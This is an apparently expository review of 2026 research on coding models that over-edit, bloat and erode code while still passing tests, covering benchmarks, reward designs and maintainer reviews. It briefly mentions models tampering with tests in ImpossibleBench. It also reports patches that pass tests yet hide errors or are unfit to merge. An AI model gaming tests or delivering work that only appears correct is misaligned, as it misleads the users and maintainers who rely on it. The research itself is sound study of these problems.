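A repair can change working code that had nothing to do with the bug and still pass the tests. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of this over-editing by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The function was off by one at a boundary, and changing a single line fixes it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes pass the same five tests.

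Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same input five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the length depended much more on the model than on the task.

### Measuring the excess

It is rarely certain how small a repair could have been in a real project, which makes it hard to say that one is too large. Zhu and colleagues therefore made their own bugs. They took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with reference solutions and tests, and inserted one or two small errors into each, such as `<` in place of `<=`. They kept a function only if the damaged version failed its tests. Undoing the errors gives a known repair that is about as small as possible. The functions average ten lines, half of the known repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

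The distance *d* between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. The measure of over-editing is

excess = *d*(model's repair, buggy code) − *d*(known repair, buggy code).

For example, this made-up function should return the difference between the highest and lowest price, but adds them instead.

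```python
def price_range(prices):
    return max(prices) + min(prices)
```

The body has ten tokens, and replacing `+` with `-` repairs it, so the known repair has a distance of 1/10 = 0.10. Suppose a model writes this instead:

```python
def price_range(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return max(prices) - min(prices)
```

It replaced one token and inserted six, and its version has 16 tokens, so the distance is 7/16 = 0.44. The excess is 0.34. The addition also makes the function return 0 for an empty list instead of raising an error, which hides the error as a catch-all handler would.

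In a typical function from the benchmark, which has about 110 tokens, the same six tokens would produce an excess of only about 0.05. An excess of 0.2 would require inserting roughly 30 tokens.

To test whether the measure matches human judgment, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. When most of them agreed on which repair was easier to review, that repair had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases, and when most agreed on which was more faithful to the original, it had the lower excess in 96.9%. Added cognitive complexity, a second measure that counts new branches and nesting, matched the developers' judgments only about 70% of the time.

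A legitimate repair can also have high excess if it fixes the bug in a different way. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one person judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. So perhaps a sixth of the repairs the measure flags are not over-edited.

### What the models add

To find out what the extra code does, Zhu and colleagues collected 8,195 passing repairs by five leading models and looked at the 530 with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labelled those 530 and could give each repair several labels.

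| Type of excess | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | One condition needed changing, and the model also added parsing of JSON text and checks for infinite numbers |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | The model replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | The model wrote a file as a single list instead of one record per line |
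| New features | 23.6% | Two numbers needed changing, and the model drew a new plot with a legend and a grid |
| Backup data or resources | 3.2% | The model added a fixed word list to use if the normal one was unavailable |

GPT-5.5 had written 213 of the 530 repairs it labelled. Without those, rewritten data flow is the most common type at 69.7%, and defensive checks fall to 53.0%. Four other models labelled a sample in much the same way, although agreement was only moderate on what counts as a changed output.

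Some of these extra changes may be good programming. A function that rejects bad input may well be better than one that doesn't, and CodeRabbit complained that AI pull requests had too few guardrails. In *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, a Hacker News discussion of an earlier version of this research, one programmer recalls the old advice to "refactor as you go", which people seldom followed but models now follow.

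I think the objection is reasonable when the request is for new code or for a repair that makes the function sturdier. It is weaker when the request is only to fix a bug, because a reviewer has to read all 60 lines to find the one that matters, and the tests don't check whether the other 59 are right. The objection doesn't justify changed outputs, because a program that reads the file one record at a time will break when it receives a single list. But Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the added checks work or help, and they asked their developers which repair was easier to review, not which one they preferred.

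### Asking for a smaller repair

If models over-edit because they cannot find the bug, telling them to edit less should have little effect or make them fail. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 50 settings, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two settings. The ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible."

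The added clause reduced the excess in every setting. The mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and for GPT-5.5 with reasoning it fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Added complexity fell by 26.6%. Correctness, measured by Pass@1, rose by 2.3 percentage points on average and was higher in 40 of the 50 settings. Stricter wording reduced the excess further in Qwen3-14B, the only model that received it. With a limit of three edited lines, the model's excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024, and it repaired as many functions as before.

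This is about as clear as evidence from prompts gets. The models can make the small repair but often don't by default. Lack of ability explains little of this, though it may explain some of the excess that remains. The word "complete" in the ordinary request could be read as an invitation to add things, so the default in everyday use may be somewhat better than the benchmark suggests. The models also had to return the whole function, whereas coding agents can often replace a few lines. That might be why the programmer Simon Willison wrote in the same discussion that he had not seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while".

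Greater ability does not reliably cure the habit either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess among passing repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Reasoning slightly reduced the excess in most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.30 and added more complexity with reasoning than without it. Successive releases moved in different directions, as these results without reasoning (or with the minimum, for GPT-5) show:

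| Developer | Mean excess under the ordinary request, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.278; Sonnet 4: 0.151; Sonnet 4.6: 0.101 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.310; GPT-5: 0.397; GPT-5.4: 0.327; GPT-5.5: 0.299 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 0.201; V3.1: 0.235; V3.2: 0.275 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5: 0.188; GLM 5: 0.097; GLM 5.1: 0.109 |

Over-editing seems to decrease as Anthropic's models become more capable, but to increase as DeepSeek's models receive more training. The most likely explanation is that the developers trained their models differently, in ways they have not published. GPT-4.1 hardly ever cheated in *ImpossibleBench* but over-edits about as much as GPT-5.5, so tampering with tests and rewriting functions probably have different causes.

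### Rewarding restraint

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make smaller repairs, using 4,141 damaged programs. In the reinforcement learning version, a repair that fails the tests scores −0.2, and a repair that passes scores

0.1 − excess.

The minimal fix to `price_range` would score 0.1. The version with the extra check would score 0.1 − 0.34 = −0.24, slightly worse than a repair that doesn't work. One might expect such a severe penalty to make the model change too little code.

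On 20 types of bug that were absent from the training, the model reached a Pass@1 of 0.782 with a mean excess of 0.050. Its score on LiveCodeBench, which tests general programming, stayed about the same (33.2%, from 32.6% before training). A model given supervised fine-tuning on the known repairs reached a Pass@1 of 0.932 on the types of bug it had trained on but only 0.458 on the others, and its LiveCodeBench score fell to 17.7%. It had apparently learned to undo particular errors. Supervised training can do better, however. *PAFT* (2026) teaches models to copy the stable parts of a program by default, and reports more passing repairs than ordinary fine-tuning on two sets of Java bugs, with smaller edits in most settings.

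Two further results suggest that a model can easily learn to avoid unnecessary edits. Training a small set of added weights, with the original model left unchanged, worked almost as well as training the whole model (0.797 and 0.051). What the model learned also carried over to real Java bugs, where the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The share of bugs repaired hardly changed, but it was only about 7% to begin with.

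Zhu and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for passing tests alone. It had a Pass@1 of 0.735 and an excess of 0.189, nearly four times that of the model with the edit penalty. A reward for small edits alone produced more passing repairs (0.775), which they attribute largely to how they built the tasks, because a correct solution to those tasks is a small edit.

We cannot tell from the excess of 0.189 whether training on tests made the edits larger, because the comparison of rewards has no figure for the untrained model. A separate run has one, 0.089, but it is not directly comparable. That run used a different evaluation set, with exactly one bug per program, and excess was generally lower there. The model trained with the edit penalty had an excess of 0.024 in that run and 0.050 in the main one. If the untrained model's excess scaled the same way, it would have been around 0.185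 in the main evaluation, almost the same as after training on tests. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that training on tests mostly left the excess uncorrected rather than increasing it.

### Before and after training on tests alone

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair functions in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They used GRPO twice on the same data for the same number of steps, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with an added penalty for large edits. They measured how many repairs were correct, and how many were both correct and no larger than the reference repair, counted in lines. All figures are percentages of attempts.

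| Model and language | Reward | Correct | Correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | Untrained | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| | Correctness | 89.8 | 47.4 |
| | Correctness and small edits | 91.2 | 81.6 |
| 7B, Verilog | Untrained | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| | Correctness | 68.4 | 8.5 |
| | Correctness and small edits | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| 3B, Python | Untrained | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| | Correctness | 80.5 | 34.3 |
| | Correctness and small edits | 79.1 | 68.0 |
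| 3B, Verilog | Untrained | 45.9 | 34.1 |
| | Correctness | 47.9 | 18.6 |
| | Correctness and small edits | 52.6 | 37.4 |

In three of the four cases, training on correctness alone caused degradation. The 7-billion-parameter model repaired more Verilog functions than before, but its minimal repairs fell from 36.7% of attempts to 8.5%. Harder tasks can't explain that drop, because the number of minimal repairs itself fell. The exception is the smaller model in Python, which shows neglect rather than degradation, because its minimal repairs stayed level while it learned to repair many more functions.

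The tendency to write oversized patches also spread to a language the training did not include. After correctness training on Python alone, minimal repairs in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and correct repairs fell from 57.1% to 48.8%.

One printed example shows how a rewrite can miss part of the bug. A function should round halves away from zero, so that −14.5 becomes −15, but the buggy version had the two rounding directions reversed. The model trained with the edit penalty swapped two lines. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function with a shorter one, which rounds 14.5 correctly but still rounds −14.5 to −14.

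Ke and colleagues think a reward for correctness favours rewriting because the model makes large changes to reach a correct solution without locating the error. That seems plausible for their tasks, where the prompt describes the whole problem. A model that is unsure which line is wrong can ignore the old code and solve the problem again, and if rewriting passes more often than guessing at the faulty line, GRPO will reinforce rewriting. With Zhu and colleagues' prompts, however, models that kept more of the code passed slightly more often, so a reward for passing might even encourage smaller edits on some tasks. Neither study reports whether the untrained model's large or small edits passed more often.

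Training on tests can't be the only cause of oversized patches. Ke and colleagues also tried GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in 2023, before test-based training became a major stage. It repaired 69.5% of the Verilog functions, but only 2.3% of its attempts were both correct and minimal. Asking for minimal changes raised that to 22.1%, although correct repairs fell to 56.0%. Models that learn by writing whole programs, and then from people who like complete-looking answers, could easily acquire the habit of rewriting code from scratch. I suspect that over-editing comes from this earlier training and that rewarding correctness can make it considerably worse. The evidence for the effect of rewards comes from small models and short functions, and nobody outside the AI laboratories can say how far it applies to commercial models.

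The remedy needed only a small edit penalty. In the Python run with the larger model, the penalty subtracted at most 0.05 from a reward of 1 and applied only when at least 80% of the attempts at a task were correct, so a correct repair always received a much higher reward than a wrong one. The small penalty works because when every attempt passes, the rewards differ only by the penalty, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which scales differences of a few hundredths up to advantages of ordinary size.

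### Patches to whole projects

Over-editing is easiest to measure in short functions, but people mostly worry about it in patches to large projects. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches by 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' own fixes. Every system's patches were larger on average, and the median system's had 122% more added and deleted lines combined. Some of the most extreme figures come from test files and scripts that the agents left behind, so they overstate the changes to the program itself.

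In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the stronger systems wrote larger patches. The 12 that solved the most issues exceeded the developers' fixes by 223%, and the 12 that solved the fewest by 118%. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly had the largest excess, at 406%, against 96% for those that don't. Explicit instructions to keep patches small made no visible difference (209% with them and 191% without). That seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but they changed the wording of the instructions for the same model, whereas Luo and colleagues compared different systems. The people who built some of these systems may have added such an instruction because their system wrote too much.

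None of this evidence isolates the effect of training. DeepSWE, one of the 28 systems, offers some evidence about it because Together AI trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. Its patches were 70% larger than the developers', an excess well below the median for the 28 systems. So reinforcement learning on software tasks does not always produce unusually large patches, but finding out what it changed would require a comparison with Qwen3-32B's patches in the same setup.

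Luo and colleagues' remedy, RECAP, uses a second, smaller model to shorten each patch afterwards, without changing the agent. Across four systems, it cut the average excess in changed lines from 242% to 4%, and each system solved between 4 fewer and 24 more issues out of 500. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet shortened the patches instead, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer issues than it originally had. With Ke and colleagues' method, which they had developed for single functions, each solved 49 to 102 fewer. The paper also reports gains of up to 42 solved issues, but those come from a mode that keeps a shortened patch only if it passes the same tests that decide whether the issue counts as solved.

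## Code that agents extend again and again

A messy patch does most of its harm later, when somebody has to change the program again. Training on separate tasks does not capture that harm, because each task ends when the tests have run. Several recent studies measure it by having agents build on their own code.

*SlopCodeBench*, by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint of each problem. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and extends its own program.

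One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

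The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the structure itself. It never sees the tests. Each checkpoint starts a fresh session, so the agent can learn about its earlier decisions only by reading the code.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in the developers' own agent software, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. No model solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is harsh because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the newly added tests at 28.1% of checkpoints.

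### Verbosity and structural erosion

The benchmark scores the code in two ways that do not depend on the tests. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated / all lines of code.

The flags come from 137 rules for patterns such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 80/200 = 0.40.

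*Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of points where the function branches. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. For a program with three functions, the calculation looks like this:

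| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass | Above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 | No |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 | No |

The total mass is 182, and function A has 150 of it, so erosion is 150/182 = 0.82.

Suppose the next feature needs five more branches and about 20 lines. If the agent adds them to function A, the function's complexity rises to 20 and its length to about 121 lines. Its mass is then 220, and erosion rises to 220/252 = 0.87. If the agent instead writes a new function with a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, the total mass becomes 212 and erosion falls to 0.71.

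The cutoff at 10 makes the measure somewhat crude. Splitting function A into two functions with a complexity of 8 each would reduce erosion to zero, even if nobody could understand one half without reading the other. So a low score doesn't guarantee a good design, though a high score does mean that a few large functions contain most of the branching.

### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the start and the end of a problem, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0.

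In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The tool's main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at the eighth and last. The first version read the command-line options with Python's standard library, but the last used a handwritten loop with nearly identical pairs of branches for seven options. The model never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

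Programs written by people also get more complicated as they grow. Orlanski and colleagues therefore applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each. Average erosion was 0.34 in the current versions of these repositories and 0.68 across the agents' checkpoints. Average verbosity was 0.19 in the repositories and 0.44 across the checkpoints.

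The erosion comparison is fairer than the verbosity comparison. The verbosity rules are based partly on wasteful code that agents had written, so they are likely to flag agents more than people. Verbosity also rose in 68% of human repositories, fairly close to the agents' share, while erosion rose in only 53% of them.

Erosion in the agents' code grew about five times as fast per step as in the human repositories, but the steps are hardly comparable. Each agent checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small new program, while a human commit may change one line of a huge old one. Like other comparisons between agents and people, this one does not show whether training on tests caused the difference.

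### Opposite trends at two developers

Successive models from the same developer give a better idea of whether erosion shrinks as ability grows. The table shows their average erosion and the share of checkpoints at which they passed all the new tests.

| Developer | Model | Erosion | New tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 17.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 20.9 |
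| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 20.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 21.9 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 26.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 23.5 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 28.1 |

Both developers' models solved more checkpoints over time, but erosion fell only in OpenAI's models. If models wrote overgrown functions just because they could not do better, erosion should have fallen for both developers. A difference in ability does not seem to explain this, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 were about equally good at the tasks, yet their erosion differed by 0.25. Opus 4.7 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states outright, slightly more often (65.8% against 62.8%), and GPT-5.4 passed the full set of new tests slightly more often.

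Erosion varies widely within each model, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.20. If each of the 36 problems counts as one independent observation, each average has a standard error of about 0.03. By that rough calculation, OpenAI's fall of 0.24 is much too large to be chance, but Anthropic's rise of 0.06 could well be chance. The safer conclusion is that erosion fell sharply in OpenAI's models and did not fall in Anthropic's.

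The agent software also differs between developers, and its version changed with nearly every model. This may not matter much, because when Orlanski and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 in three different programs, including Claude Code, its erosion was 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72. But they did not run any Claude model in Codex or any GPT model in Claude Code, which would have been the most useful check.

Agents also differ in how complex their code is in everyday use. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined real pull requests by five agents and found that Claude Code typically nested code four levels deep, compared with three for the others, and used the most branches per line. These differences were small, and they may reflect different kinds of work, since Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger.

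#### Newer models

Neither trend has continued. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, includes newer models, some at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Erosion, medium effort | Erosion, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.700 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.658 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.701 | 0.559 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.789 | 0.754 |
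| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.704 | – |

The earlier Claude and GPT models in the comparison ran at high effort, between these two settings. In the three newer models with results at both settings, erosion was lower at the higher setting. This makes OpenAI's reversal harder to attribute to the difference in effort, because GPT-5.6 Sol had more erosion at extra-high effort than GPT-5.5 had at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed the new tests at 32.1% of checkpoints, more than any other model on the leaderboard. Anthropic's newest models have less erosion than Opus 4.7, at least at extra-high effort.

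Extra effort did not help Opus 5.5 pass the tests. It passed the new tests at 29.6% of checkpoints with medium effort and 27.6% with extra-high effort, which cost four times as much. If the effort setting is responsible for the lower erosion, the model can write better-structured code than it does at medium effort, but the better structure hardly affects whether it passes the tests.

However, some of these differences may come from the prompts, which the leaderboard does not label. It lists GPT-5.4 three times at the same effort, with erosion of 0.280, 0.394 and 0.509, which match the paper's results for three different prompts. The verbosity scores are even harder to compare because they changed between two versions of the leaderboard. For example, Snorkel AI first gave Opus 4.5 a verbosity of 0.297 and later 0.434 for what appears to be the same run.

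These ups and downs resemble the differences between developers in how much their models over-edit single functions. Neither growing ability nor more test-based training explains them well, so unpublished changes in how each company trains its models are again the more plausible cause.

### What prompts can and cannot change

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that ask for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, abnormal defensive checks and similar habits. The "plan-first" prompt asks it to plan before coding and to refactor at the end, improving the code's structure without changing what the program does.

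Orlanski and colleagues describe the size of the effect inconsistently. Their abstract gives a reduction in initial verbosity and erosion of "up to a third", while their summary of results gives up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The averages over all checkpoints for the anti-slop prompt are:

| Model | Erosion, ordinary prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Reduction | Verbosity, ordinary prompt | Verbosity, anti-slop | Reduction |
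|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 34% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 58% | 0.32 | 0.21 | 36% |

"Up to a third" is therefore about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository (0.34). One paragraph of instructions removes about half of the erosion in the code they ordinarily write, so a lack of ability cannot explain much of that erosion.

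Despite the improvement, the code passed every test at fewer checkpoints. Across the three models, the share of such checkpoints fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and 8.2% with the plan-first prompt. Both prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint, by an average of 12.1%.

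The prompts made the code cleaner at the start but did much less to slow its decay. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may partly explain why it did not stop the decay. From the second checkpoint on, it also includes the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below." An agent that follows this instruction will not reorganize old code, though stopping erosion usually requires it. The plan-first prompt has no such line and includes an instruction to refactor, but the code still decayed. Neither prompt included an instruction to find overgrown functions from earlier checkpoints and break them up, so agents might be able to stop the decay if asked more directly.

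Rewarding small edits is one remedy for oversized patches, because it discourages unnecessary rewriting. But it may also discourage splitting an overgrown function, which takes a large edit. Each patch might therefore improve while the program as a whole gets worse. Nobody seems to have tested this on a sequence of tasks.

### Does the mess make the next task harder?

In *SlopCodeBench*, a program's erosion hardly predicted how later work on it went, although the usual argument against messy code is that it slows down or spoils that work. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. The strongest correlation under other cutoffs and ways of weighting length was −0.136, still weaker than the −0.212 for the program's length. Erosion correlated weakly with higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.167), but length predicted that better too (0.502).

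If, as these figures suggest, eroded programs pass the next checkpoint's tests about as often as other programs, then rewarding an agent for passing those tests as well as the current ones would do little to discourage erosion. However, the correlation pools different problems and models, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task, where the relationship could be stronger.

A correlation can also hide an effect, because harder problems may produce both messier code and lower pass rates, or the reverse. Two experiments avoid this by giving an agent the same task on two versions of the code, one written by people and one by the agent.

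#### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once on code containing its own. The instructions and hidden tests are the same both times.

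Five agent systems with two models each produced 1,996 such pairs. The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both versions start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which gives an idea of the noise.

Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's code already failed tests from earlier tasks.

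| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Difference in solving the new task | New task solved and all earlier tests passed, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The pairs with inherited failures account for about nine tenths of the overall difference. The 1.9% partly follows from the definition, because an agent could succeed only by fixing an old fault that nobody had asked it to fix. But these agents also solved the new task less often.

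In one case, an agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a string. The agent's code lost the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. For the next task, the agent copied the faulty logic into another part of the program and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead of its own, it solved that task.

Some inherited failures do not come from faults in code the agent wrote. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so that change was missing from the code. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and in some of those the agent may only have chosen a different name from the developers. When Pan and colleagues looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results, the share of new tasks the agents solved was still 4.4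 points lower.

Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage in building on an agent's code once it passed the earlier tests, and they conclude that such code is as good a starting point for the next agent as the developers' own. The evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion, because their strongest result is for passing all the new and earlier tests together. For solving the new task alone, the confidence interval runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a modest disadvantage remains possible.

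They also looked at whether properties of the agent's changes could explain why it sometimes failed on its own code but succeeded on the developers'. Size, complexity and the number of affected parts of the program did not predict this, but there were only 36 such cases. The opposite result, where the agent succeeded only on its own code, was more likely when the changes were simpler, so complexity may still matter somewhat.

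The changes were also small, with the developers' solutions typically changing 17 lines in one file. People had written the surrounding program, so messy code could accumulate much less than in *SlopCodeBench*, where the agent writes everything. Still, the disadvantage grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

#### CodeThread

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a framework that provides a stricter test of code that already passes. Patel and colleagues took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the bodies of the functions involved, and had a model rewrite the missing code from a description. They kept the model's version only if it passed all the existing tests but did not yet solve the benchmark's original task. The model then attempted that task starting from its own version and from the human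 one.

Inherited test failures therefore cannot explain any difference, but the agents still did worse on agent code. Their success rates were lower in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where it solved 45.2% of the tasks on human code and 32.0% on its own code. In 454 cases, only one of the two attempts at a task succeeded, and in 64.3% of those it was the attempt on human code.

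To find out why, Patel and colleagues analysed 405 of those cases with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome. Four standard measures of the complexity and length of the inherited code had no detectable effect. For cyclomatic complexity, the odds ratio was 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61), where 1 means no effect.

The only property of the inherited code that mattered was whether the model had changed how it checks inputs or handles errors. For example, a model's version might use an empty value for a missing attribute where the human version raises an error. With such changes, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (1.15 to 2.92), which would raise a 60% chance to about 73%. This is some of the best evidence that swallowed exceptions and unneeded checks cause trouble later, even when every existing test passes.

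This is only an association. The twelve features together explained little of the variation, and another language model labelled the changes in error handling. When that model examined the failures on agent code, it traced only about a fifth of them to such a change, so most of the disadvantage remains unexplained.

The method may also exaggerate the disadvantage. Patel and colleagues discarded any rewritten version that already solved the later task, and some of those were probably the models' best work. The human code comes from well-known projects that the models have very likely seen in training, perhaps along with the real solution to the task. That solution would fit the human version better than an unfamiliar rewrite. Pan and colleagues generally used less well-known projects, which could be one reason they found no clear disadvantage in passing code. Another could be that many tasks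 in SWE-Maintain are independent of the earlier ones, whereas the later task in CodeThread usually concerns the functions the model rewrote.

### How much harm is hidden

The two experiments disagree about whether agent code that passes its tests makes later work harder, but code complexity doesn't explain the later failures in either one. That weakens the claim that test-based training does harm by producing badly structured code that the tests don't catch. *SlopCodeBench* shows that agents keep adding logic to functions that are already too large, but there is little evidence so far that this makes the next agent fail.

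The claim is better supported for behaviour that the tests do not check. In SWE-Maintain, the most serious faults were hidden only from the agent, and running the tests from earlier tasks after every change would reveal them. A reward that included those tests would discourage such faults without any measure of code quality. The changes in error handling that Patel and colleagues found are harder to detect, because they passed every existing test. Extra tests of how a program responds to bad input would probably reduce these changes more than a penalty for complexity would.

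All these results concern agents building on agent-written code. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, while a person may need an hour and still miss something, so erosion could matter far more to human maintainers. It could also matter more after ten tasks than after two or three.

Researchers could help settle this by taking a program from a late checkpoint in *SlopCodeBench*, having a skilled programmer clean it up without changing its behaviour, and running the same agent on both versions. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the beginning of a problem to the end, and the comparison would show how much of that increase comes from messy code and how much from the program's size.

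## Passing patches judged by project maintainers

Messy code may be a bigger problem for human maintainers than for agents, and maintainers decide which changes enter a project. METR (2026) had four maintainers review patches written by language models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. After correcting for strict reviewing, METR found that roughly half of the passing patches were not good enough to merge into the project's main code.

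Five models released between June 2024 and September 2025 wrote the AI patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by the models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, although they may have recognized some of the human ones or guessed from the style.

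Maintainers could accept each patch or request changes. METR made the review more lenient by deleting debugging files the agents left behind, and by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests because the agents' instructions had not called for proper ones.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. A request for changes therefore doesn't prove that a patch is unfit to merge. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model's normalized rate is 34/68, or 50%.

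METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 57% of the issues on average, and that the maintainers accepted patches for about 22%. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points and the maintainers turned down three in five passing patches. The correction divides 22% by 0.68, which gives 32% and reduces the gap to about 25 points. The published gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

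This assumes that maintainers reject good patches by models as often as good patches by people. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's standard error doesn't account for this uncertainty. But the gap would still be about 17 points at the low end of that range and about 30 at the high end.

The maintainers might also have requested changes over minor issues. To check this, METR counted the patches that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this easier standard. The models' normalized scores on it were again roughly half of their test scores.

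### Slower gains under human review

The normalized acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score from older to newer models. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than for the gap itself. Its standard error is 5.5 points, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference also depends on the choice of models and projects. Without GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best on the benchmark when it came out, it falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn issues, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

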